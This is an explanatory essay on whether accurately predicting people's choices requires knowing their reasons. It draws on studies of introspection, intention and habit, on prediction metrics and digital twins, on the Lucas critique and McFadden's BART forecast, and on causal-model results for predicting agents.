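# Does accurately predicting a person's choices require understanding their reasons?

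## Predicting a choice, knowing a reason and knowing someone's good

Predicting a person's choices means forecasting what they will buy, answer, join or agree to from information about them, such as their age, past behaviour or online activity. Retailers, pollsters and insurers routinely make such forecasts, and many of their methods include no account of why people choose as they do. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about how much a successful forecast shows about the person. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one: what the person will choose, why they will choose it, and whether it is good for them.

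A student buys a coffee at four o'clock on most weekday afternoons. After serving her for two months, a barista can usually predict tomorrow's order. He may not know whether she buys it to stay awake, to get out of the library or to run into a friend, and he may have no view on whether she would be better off without it.

Her flatmate might know exactly why she drinks it and still be the worse forecaster, because people often fail to do what they mean to do. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. Squared, that means about 17% of the variation in behaviour is associated with variation in intention. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reports that reviews covering a wider range of behaviours put the share at 18 to 23%. Intentions differ from reasons,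 and crude questionnaires probably make the link look weaker than it is. Still, if intentions predict behaviour this poorly, also knowing the reasons behind them is unlikely to be enough to predict it accurately.

A sleep researcher could partly judge whether the coffee is good for the student without predicting her order or asking why she buys it. In the randomised trial *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep*, participants who took 400 mg of caffeine four hours before bedtime reported sleeping about an hour less, and taking about 25 minutes longer to fall asleep, than when they took 100 mg, roughly one cup's worth. When they took the caffeine eight or twelve hours before bed, the size of the dose made no significant difference. So if the student goes to bed at midnight, a single cup at four in the afternoon probably has little effect on her sleep, while four strong cups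 at eight in the evening would probably shorten it. Sleep is only part of her good, meaning what makes her life go well for her, and theories of wellbeing differ on what else it includes.

### Correlates, reasons and explanations

A correlate is a feature that goes together with a choice in the data, whether or not it helps produce the choice. The student's coffee correlates with the hour of the day and with the reusable cup in her bag, although taking the cup away would hardly stop her from having coffee. A reason is a consideration on which a person bases a choice, such as a belief, an aim or a value. The same feature can be both. For example, tiredness may go with coffee in the student's records and also be what she has in mind when she stands up from her desk.

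The barista is a correlate-based predictor who has no explicit account of the student's reasons. A reason-based predictor represents what a person believes and wants, and derives the choice from that. It would start from the student's belief that coffee will keep her awake and her wish to finish an essay, and infer that she is going to buy a coffee.

The reason a person acts on, which philosophers call a motivating reason, can differ from a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even if infidelity could favour a killing, nothing favours this one. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, showed that a person can have either kind of reason without the other. Someone who jumps into a canal because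 of a false belief has a motivating reason but no normative one. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know of it.

The reason as the person sees it is the one that matters for predicting their choice. Someone predicting what Othello will do needs to know that Iago has convinced him Desdemona is unfaithful. Knowing that she is faithful doesn't help with that prediction, but it is necessary for protecting his interests or hers.

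The explanation a person gives afterwards is a report about a reason, and it can be mistaken. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* studied a case almost exactly like the student's, following the everyday coffee drinking of 112 American college students. The researchers wrote in an essay for CNN (2022) that participants rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit in driving them to drink coffee, but a week of tracking found the two influences equally strong. In a second experiment, with 809 adults, people likewise attributed their willingness or reluctance to help a stranger to mood and overlooked habit. Participants still made the mistake when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and they also made it about other people.

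The classic evidence on such reports comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by settling on a plausible cause, not by observing the process that produced them, and that they are right when the real influence happens to be noticeable and plausible. The researchers admitted that they had little advantage over their subjects. They had found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments.

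The philosopher Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that this experiment does not show that anyone was mistaken about their reasons. Position may explain why a shopper saw the right-hand pair as smoother, but her reason for choosing it was its supposed smoothness, and she reported that correctly. Her mistake was about the stockings. Sandis argues that treating the position as her "real reason" confuses the reason why something happened with somebody's reason for doing it. BSE, for example, can be the reason why a cow died without being the cow's reason for dying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes the related argument that the sceptics mistook the causes of a decision for what introspection is supposed to reach.

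Sandis seems to be right about the stockings, but his reply is a problem for anyone who hopes to predict choices from reasons. "She will take the pair she thinks is smoothest" may truly describe the shopper's reason, but it doesn't help us predict which pair she will take. The pairs' positions on the table do help, although position is not any shopper's reason for choosing.

Sandis's reply is also limited to the moment of action. He claims only that there is no evidence of systematic error then, and allows that people may deceive themselves about their reasons soon afterwards. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) examined what people said after an experimenter had secretly swapped the option they chose for the one they had rejected. Many failed to notice and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers found very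 few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices. If someone cites a feature that only the rejected option has, she cannot have made her original choice because of it. Explanations given afterwards are therefore usable but fallible evidence, and a predictor that learns from them will take in some of their errors.

### How to score a prediction

Whether a method "predicts people's choices" depends heavily on the measure used. Pensions are a convenient example because many employers now enrol new staff in a plan automatically and let them opt out or change the terms. The share of American plans run by the investment company Vanguard that had automatic enrolment rose from 5% in 2005 to 56% in 2021, according to *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* (2023).

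Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees and 80% of them keep the default plan. That 80% is a base rate, the share of a population that makes a given choice. Predicting that every employee will keep the plan is 80% accurate, but the prediction contains no information specific to any individual and misses all 200 employees who leave the plan.

A second predictor might mark 300 employees as likely to leave, of whom 150 do. It wrongly marks 150 people who stay and misses 50 who leave, so it makes 200 mistakes and is also 80% accurate. But it identifies three-quarters of the leavers, which would be valuable to an employer who wanted to talk to them before they left. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two predictors, so researchers use several measures together.

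**Individual-level accuracy** is how close predictions come to each person's actual answers, averaged over people. For a yes-or-no choice it is simply the share of correct predictions. For answers on a scale, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between predicted and actual answer ÷ range of the scale)

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction was 6, the prediction is off by 1 on a scale with a range of 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This measure makes predictions look better than they are. Peng and colleagues used about 160 survey and experimental outcomes to test digital twins, which are language models that receive one person's data and answer as that person would, and answers drawn at random scored 0.629 on the same outcomes.

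**Correlation across people**, written r, measures how well predictions rank people on the same question. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions do not help rank people. In the pension example, the second predictor has a correlation of about 0.49 with what employees do. The forecast of "keeps it" is the same for everyone, so it cannot rank them, and researchers usually count its correlation as 0.

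Correlation can improve without any gain in accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. One predictor gives 3 for both, and another gives 3 and 5. Each is off by one point per person, so they are equally accurate, but only the second correctly ranks who feels less in control, even though it gets neither rating right. The ranking matters more to a firm deciding whom to telephone first, while a doctor deciding what one particular patient would accept needs the correct answer.

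Some studies report a different correlation, and the two are easy to confuse. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates correlation across people on one question from correlation across questions within one person's answers. The second can be high even for a predictor that cannot distinguish one person from another. Almost everyone agrees more strongly that they love their family than that they enjoy filling in forms, so the average person's answers will correlate with nearly anybody's.

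**Accuracy relative to self-consistency** compares how often a model matches a person's answers with how often the person repeats them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand Americans the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart. Participants matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model given each person's interview and other survey answers matched 72.8%. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%.

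Predicting that everyone would give the sample's most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, so a method that treats all people alike already has a relative accuracy of 75%. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, which is a substantial gain but considerably less than 92% suggests.

A predictor can match a person's answers more often than she repeats them herself, so self-consistency is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If a woman would say yes to a question 80% of the times she was asked, two of her answers would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A predictor that always said yes, ignoring her occasional no, would be right 80% of the time.

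All of these measures compare a predicted choice with an actual one, so two employees who keep the default pension count the same, whatever led them to keep it. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied automatic enrolment in American 401(k) workplace retirement plans and attributed the default's influence partly to inertia and partly to employees taking it as investment advice. An employee who keeps the default because she thinks her employer recommends it has a reason, while one who never opened the letter may have none. Whether the default contribution is good for either of them depends on factors such as her debts, her age and what else she could do with the money.

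Madrian and Shea also found that many employees who joined under automatic enrolment stayed with the default contribution rate and fund, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. A forecaster who had learned only from the earlier employees' choices would have greatly underestimated how many later employees would end up with it. In a change of conditions like this one, a predictor is used in situations that differ from those it learned from. There are three views of what the forecaster was missing. The first is that correlates are enough, so the forecaster needed only more and better data on what people do when an employer sets a default. The second is that reasons are needed once conditions change, because old patterns hold only as long as whatever produced them stays in place. The third is that predicting well is itself a grasp of reasons, so a forecaster who correctly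 predicted people's choices across enough different situations would have nothing further to understand about why they choose as they do.

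## The view that correlates are enough

People who hold that correlates are enough claim that if a forecaster has enough records of what a person has done before, and of what similar people did in similar circumstances, knowing her reasons would add little accuracy. They don't deny that the student has a reason for her coffee, or that some employees have reasons for keeping a default pension. Support for this view comes partly from the success of simple formulas and partly from evidence that reasons are hard to find out, even for the person who has them.

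### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting things like whether a student will pass a course or a parolee will reoffend. The first relies on a clinician's picture of the individual, while the second uses a statistical rule that adds up scores or is based on how often people with the same characteristics did the thing in question. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing the two, and in nearly all of them the rule was at least as accurate as the clinicians.

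*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 such studies. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Clinicians' experience made no difference to this pattern. Clinicians did relatively worse when their information included a clinical interview, which is a problem for the view that talking to people is the way to learn what they will do. The 10% advantage is modest, but even a tie would support the case for correlates, because the formula would match clinicians' accuracy without anyone having to understand the person.

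Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of combining a given set of data, which can include interviewers' ratings and people's descriptions of themselves. A formula could therefore include a patient's stated plan to stop taking a drug, coded as a number. The 136 studies are evidence against experts' informal use of what they know about someone's reasons, but they don't show that the reasons carry no information.

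Meehl himself supplied the best-known exception. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that he has just broken his leg. She would sensibly overrule the equation, which has no term for broken legs, because she understands what a trip to the cinema involves. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct. Understanding therefore helps in rare cases like the broken leg, but only if the expert can recognise them.

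### Prediction as the test of a theory

The economist Milton Friedman applied a similar standard to whole theories in a 1953 essay. He argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book that shares the essay's title, describes the essay as the most cited and most controversial methodological writing in twentieth-century economics.

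Friedman's example is an expert billiard player. We could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he plays as if he knew the mathematics of the best angles, could measure the table by eye and could calculate instantly. The player does none of this, and may say that he just figures out each shot. The predictions still work, because a player who couldn't get roughly the same results would not be an expert. Similarly, Friedman argued that economists can predict prices by supposing that firms maximise their expected returns, whether or not any manager works out marginal costs. He thought that asking managers how they set prices was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long.

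Friedman's argument supports the case for correlates less clearly than this suggests. His hypothesis assumes that the player has a certain aim and some knowledge, and predicts what someone with both would do. That makes it a reason-based predictor. It needn't describe the player's actual thinking, but it must assume the right aim. If the player has taken a bribe to lose, calculating the best shot will give the wrong prediction. The argument therefore supports ignoring how a person arrives at a choice much better than it supports ignoring what the person is trying to achieve.

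The statistician Leo Breiman went further and gave up on describing the process that produces the data. His paper *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) divides statisticians into two groups. The larger, which he put at 98%, assumes an equation for how nature produces the data and draws conclusions from the fitted equation. The other 2% treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on data held back for testing. Breiman had joined the minority while working as a consultant. In one project he built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that used a compound's mass spectrum to predict with 95% accuracy whether it contained chlorine.

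Breiman compared single decision trees, which people can follow step by step, with random forests, which take a vote among many trees and are almost impossible to follow. On a letter-recognition task, using a forest instead of a single tree cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a set of diabetes cases it barely helped, reducing the rate from 25.3% to 24.2%. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and try to understand it afterwards.

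Breiman also argued against inferring explanations from a model because it fits well. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the five that best predict an outcome. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the best. Each set gives a different account of which variables matter. If the outcome were customers leaving a bank, one set might include fees and another a recent house move, and their accuracy would not show which explanation was right. Breiman was criticizing colleagues who trusted their equations, but his argument applies equally to anyone who infers a person's reasons from a successful forecast.

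Two statisticians, David Cox and Bradley Efron, objected at the time. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, quotes Efron's remark that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient", and Cox's view that the broader objective is a description of the data that is potentially causal. Looking back after twenty years in *The Two Cultures*, Kass complained that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole. A bank that only wants to know which customers will leave could accept these objections without changing its methods. It should worry more about Breiman's stated assumption that all the data come independently from one unknown distribution. A good score on held-back data is evidence about future customers only if they resemble past ones in the relevant ways. The pension forecaster's new employees differed from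 the earlier ones in a relevant way, because their employer had changed the default.

### Doubts about stated reasons

A forecaster who wants to use people's reasons usually has to ask for them. The stocking experiment was one of several in which Nisbett and Wilson found the answers unreliable. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the target answer. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

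People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

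Nisbett and Wilson described some of the experiments to people who hadn't taken part and asked them what would influence behaviour. Their guesses closely resembled the participants' own reports. If a stranger with a written description gives the same explanation as the participant, a forecaster gains nothing by asking the participant.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that a cue might have been necessary for a response without being its most important cause. The detergent figures support this. If 10% of students name Tide without a cue and 20% with one, about half of the cued students who said Tide would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may well be true of them.

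These experiments could show only that a group's explanations were wrong overall. Secret swaps, like those in Johansson and Hall's 2006 study, can show that a particular person's explanation is wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included swaps that participants claimed afterwards to have noticed. They were no better at noticing swaps between faces that looked very different.

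The researchers called this choice blindness, and it also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) offered people jams to taste and teas to smell, and secretly switched the samples after they had chosen. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

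People who invent reasons for a swapped choice don't necessarily invent them for real ones. Some of Johansson and colleagues' participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so they were still reporting their actual reasons. One praised a woman's smile while holding the photograph of a solemn face. A choice between two strangers' faces also matters little to the person making it, and people would presumably notice a swap in a more important choice, such as a house.

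The best recent evidence in favour of self-reports comes partly from hypothetical choices about housing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average within-person correlation between the two sets of weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. A panel of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

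About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues also repeated the bystander test by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer to work out the weights. The observers did clearly worse than the choosers, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so asking the person was worthwhile here, unlike in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

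The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues showed participants a list of the attributes and told them to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that nobody would think to list, such as a word learned a few minutes earlier. People seem to be fairly good at reporting how they weighed considerations they knew they were weighing, and bad at noticing anything else that affected them. Someone who thinks correlates are enough can still reply that Morris and colleagues worked out the true weights from the choices alone, so a forecaster with a record of 100 choices doesn't need the person's report. But a letting agent meeting a new client has no such record, so it would help to ask the client for their reasons.

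### Forecasting oneself and forecasting others

Knowing your own reasons can make you worse at predicting your own behaviour. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students at Cornell University about a coming charity sale of daffodils. 83% expected to buy at least one flower, and on average they thought that 56% of their fellow students would. In the end 43% did, so their predictions were 13 percentage points too high for others and 40 points too high for themselves.

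A forecaster who took each student at their word would have been right about at most 60% of them. That figure assumes that all of the 43% who bought a daffodil had predicted they would, and adds the 17% who expected not to buy. Predicting that nobody would buy one would have been right 57% of the time. The students presumably meant what they said. They relied on their good intentions when predicting their own behavior, but made more allowance for what people usually do when predicting how others would behave.

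However, Epley and Dunning's later paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), makes the case for base rates look weaker. People again overestimated how likely they were to do admirable things such as voting, and were less biased about their peers. But their predictions about themselves correlated better with who actually acted. A forecaster can correct the overestimate by looking at what happened last time, but general facts about students don't reveal which of them will vote. It therefore makes sense to ask people what they intend and then lower the estimates accordingly.

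In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012), the philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that people predict one another mostly from correlates, rather than by working out what others believe and want, as many philosophers and psychologists had supposed. These correlates include a person's character traits, social role and past behaviour, and what people normally do in the situation. A diner, for example, expects the waiter to bring the bill without considering the waiter's beliefs. On her account, we turn to reasons mainly when someone does something odd and we want to explain or justify it.

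*Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) argues that machines need to represent people's goals and motives to predict them, but one of its examples unintentionally illustrates the view that correlates are enough. To show how well humans predict each other, the paper describes an elderly person standing in a hallway, whom we expect to take the lift and not the stairs. That prediction needs little more than the person's age. The paper's other example is harder for Andrews's account. Children walking to school along the pavement see an ice cream van across the road and run towards it. A driver who noticed the van and knew what children want would slow down, while one who had only watched how the children were moving would not expect them to run across.

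A defender of correlates could answer that "children run towards ice cream vans" is a regularity, which a forecaster could learn from enough street footage. That may be true, but the driver doesn't need the footage, and would also slow down for a puppy or a lost football. Traits raise a similar difficulty. Calling someone generous describes both how she has behaved and what she cares about, so a prediction from traits may contain a rough account of her reasons. The same ambiguity affects software that estimates people's personality traits from their Facebook Likes.

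### Habit

The case for correlates is strongest where people act from habit. A habit is a link between a setting and a response that forms through repetition, until the setting prompts the response with little or no deliberation. The record of past behaviour then reflects the habit that will produce the next action, and the reason the person started may no longer affect what they do.

People's daily movements can be very regular. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used three months of phone records from 50,000 people to trace which mast each person was near from hour to hour. They measured the uncertainty about a person's next location, given the sequence of earlier ones, as an entropy of S bits, which is equivalent to guessing among 2^S equally likely places. If the typical user had been equally likely to be in any of their usual places, S would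 have been about 6, equivalent to 64 places. Accounting for the order and timing of their visits reduced S to about 0.8, equivalent to fewer than two places.

From S and the number of places N, the researchers derived the largest share of correct predictions, Π, that any method could achieve:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the prediction will be right, and the last is the uncertainty about where the person is if it's wrong. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π comes to about 0.93, which matches the average Song and colleagues reported. Π varied surprisingly little between people who stayed near home and people who regularly travelled long distances.

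The 93% is an upper limit, and no actual predictor in the study reached it. Simply guessing the place where a person was most often found at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Many of the hours counted also involve no choice about where to be. If someone is asleep at home from midnight to seven, a forecaster can be right about her location for seven hours without learning anything about what she would do with a free afternoon.

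In *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) examined when past behaviour predicts later behaviour better than intention does. Their meta-analysis separated things people do daily or weekly in a stable setting, such as wearing a seat belt, from things they do once or twice a year in less stable settings, such as getting a flu jab. They estimated how strongly past behaviour and intention each predicted later behaviour, holding the other constant, on a standardised scale where 0 means no relationship.

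| | Past behaviour | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, in a stable setting | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Infrequent, in an unstable setting | 0.12 | 0.62 |

A person's past behaviour, then, predicts routine behaviour better than their intentions do, though intentions still add something. Past behaviour is almost useless for predicting occasional behaviour in unfamiliar settings, where intentions provide most of the available information. An intention usually results from a person's reasons, so someone who knows the reasons is more likely to work out the intention.

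Frequency and stability go together in this comparison, so it can't show which matters more. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wood, Tam and Witt (2005) examined the setting separately by following students who moved to a new university. The students' habits of exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television tended to survive the move if the circumstances for each habit stayed similar. Where the circumstances changed, what the students did depended more on their intentions. If the coffee drinker moved to another university, the barista's two months of observation would be much less useful for predicting her choices, and her flatmate's knowledge of what she planned to do there would be more useful.

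## The view that prediction needs reasons when conditions change

People who think prediction requires understanding a person's reasons generalise from cases like the student's move to another university. They claim that a predictor can stay accurate when circumstances change only if it represents what produces the choice, and that the person's reasons are part of what produces it.

### Reasons as causes

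The argument starts from the claim that reasons cause actions, which the philosopher Donald Davidson defended in a 1963 paper reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything. Some thought that a reason explains an action only by redescribing it, as when we learn that a driver who raised his arm was signalling a turn.

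Davidson divided a reason into a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, such as wanting or valuing them, and a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Someone flips a switch because she wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. But a person can have the attitude and the belief, perform the action, and still not act for that reason. A man who wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will help may go to the gym only because his friends are there. Davidson argued that a person acts for a reason only if it causes the action, and that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative account of what it is to act for a reason.

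Suppose a man who goes to the gym reads that exercise does little for weight. He will probably stop going if he went to lose weight, and carry on if he went to see his friends. Knowing his reason would therefore help a forecaster, because the gym's log of his earlier visits could look the same in both cases.

Davidson doubted that reasons would ever make actions accurately predictable, because a person usually has several conflicting reasons and a generalisation about one of them doesn't show which one the person will act on. He compared this to knowing that a rock broke a window without knowing which blows break which windows. His thesis therefore supports the claim that a forecaster may need to know people's reasons, but doesn't show that knowing them is enough. The argument about prediction needs only the weaker claim that changing what people believe or want tends to change what they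 do, which many of Davidson's opponents could accept.

### When a correlate stops working

A correlate predicts a choice only as long as the link between them holds. The student's reusable cup predicts that she will buy coffee because she packs it when she plans to buy some. If the university gave every student a cup that clipped permanently to their bag, having a cup with her would no longer predict whether she buys coffee, even though she would like coffee as much as before.

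The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic forecasting in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using large statistical models to compare policies. These models estimated from past data how households and firms responded to income, prices and taxes, and assumed that the responses would stay the same under a new policy. Lucas argued that they would change, because people's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy alters what they can sensibly expect. For example, households spend more of a pay rise that they regard as permanent than of a temporary one. An equation fitted to ordinary fluctuations in income will therefore underestimate how much they spend at first when the government announces a permanent income supplement.

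Lucas also worked through the case of an investment tax credit, which is a tax reduction for firms that buy equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms regarded every tax change as permanent. But governments often want the credit to make firms bring purchases forward during a slump, and firms have more reason to hurry if they expect it to end soon. Lucas let q be the probability that a credit that is unavailable this year will be available next year, and p the probability that an existing credit will continue. If r is the cost of capital and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, introducing the credit increases the amount of equipment that firms want in proportion to:

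1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

Lucas set r at 0.14 and d at 0.15. If firms never expect a credit but regard it as permanent once it arrives (q = 0, p = 1), the expression equals 0.29. If credits return after five years on average and last for one year (q = 0.2, p = 0), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas thought allowing for delays in investment would probably reduce this ratio somewhat. Even so, a credit at the same rate can have very different effects depending on how long firms believe it will last, and a record of tax rates and purchases doesn't include those beliefs.

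Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept them accurate by repeatedly adjusting them in response to recent errors, which is also how a correlate-based predictor can recover after a change. But he objected that this success provides no evidence about the effects of an untried policy. Economists have disagreed about how much this problem matters in practice. Keynesians, for instance, disputed that it explained the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in the 1970s.

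Lucas's solution was to model how people form their expectations, but he thought this could work only for policies that follow settled, publicly understood rules. If a government acts unpredictably, the forecaster doesn't know what people expect and can't use their expectations to predict their choices.

### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden tried to predict whether travellers would choose Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway that San Francisco was then building. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that planners usually relied on "gravity models", which estimate the traffic between two districts from their size and the travel time between them. These models were hard to apply to an entirely new kind of transport. His team instead surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed the same people again in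 1975, after BART had started running.

McFadden assumed that people choose the option that serves them best, given its cost, the time it takes and their own tastes. His method, the multinomial logit model, gives each option i a score V based on features like these, and calculates the probability that someone chooses it:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(V) over all available options

Suppose driving scores 1 and the bus scores 0 for a group of commuters. The model predicts that 73% will drive and 27% will take the bus. If a new train also scores 0, the prediction becomes 58% for driving and 21% each for the bus and the train. The forecaster can use people's existing choices between cars and buses to estimate how much they care about time and cost, and then use the planned fares and timetable to score a train that nobody has taken.

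The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. BART itself forecast total ridership of 258,500 for that year, but the actual figure was 131,400, according to a commentary in Access Magazine.

McFadden admitted that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would use buses once BART was running. In the simple version of the model above, the new train draws the same proportion of people from cars as from buses. Bus passengers would probably switch more readily, which may partly explain why the team overestimated bus use. A correct total share also doesn't show that the model correctly predicted which people would take the train. According to the commentary, few later forecasts for railways in other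 cities came close to the actual numbers, even though McFadden's models were publicly available.

The BART forecast was impressive, but it is a single case and owed something to luck, so experiments on new choices provide a stricter test. It does show how representing what people want can help predict their response to a new option. A predictor with records of car and bus trips, but no account of what travellers cared about in them, would have had no basis for predicting use of the train. The best alternative would have been to use records from cities that already had one.

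### The diners who never order meat

Suppose a canteen has 1,000 regular customers, 100 of whom never order meat. Fifty of them avoid it out of concern for animals, and the other 50 dislike the taste. A predictor that uses past orders predicts that these 100 will refuse meat and the other 900 will eat it, and is right about everyone. The canteen then introduces cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without slaughtering animals. The 50 who were concerned about animals accept it, while the 50 who dislike the taste still refuse.

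A predictor that makes the same prediction for all 100 is now wrong about half of them, whether it predicts that they will all refuse or all accept. But if the other 900 are unaffected, it is still right about 950 of the 1,000 customers, or 95%. The correlation between its predictions and people's choices shows the problem more clearly, falling from 1 to about 0.69 if it predicts that all 100 will refuse. A manager who wants to know whether cultured meat will appeal to people who don't eat meat would learn almost nothing from the predictor, despite its high overall accuracy.

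A reason-based predictor would represent the first 50 as wanting to avoid harm to animals and believing that ordinary meat causes it. To predict that they will accept cultured meat, the predictor would also need to know that they believe this meat doesn't cause such harm. Some real people who care about animals might still refuse it because they object to taking cells from animals, distrust the producer or have lost their appetite for meat. The predictor would have to weigh these other beliefs and wants, which is the difficulty Davidson pointed out.

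Past orders can't distinguish the two groups because both reasons led to the same orders. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows mathematically that the same problem arises for AI systems. In its example, a system that recommends one of two treatments can accurately predict how each affects patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. The task is to predict what the system would recommend when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a fixed level.

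Bellot and colleagues constructed two internal models that agree on everything observed so far. For the new patients, one model gives the first treatment an average score of 0.2 and the second 0.8, while the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The system would recommend a different treatment depending on which model it had, and no amount of the old data could show which one it was. The researchers also found conditions under which past behaviour does rule out some options. These conditions are more likely to hold if the new situation was already common in the old data.

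### What Richens and Everitt proved

Davidson, Lucas and the diners make it plausible that a predictor must represent causes to stay accurate when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this claim. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision and receives a score, in an environment of variables that affect one another. A predictor is such an agent because its decision is the prediction and its score depends on whether the prediction is right.

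The agent must handle "local interventions", which change a variable from outside in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as fixing the price of coffee at £3 or raising it by £1. Suppose an agent makes the best possible decision after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all tasks that meet their conditions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. The model covers every variable that influences the score, and shows which variables directly affect which, and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

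The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision must not affect the variables that determine its own score. This excludes forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could ignore the environment.
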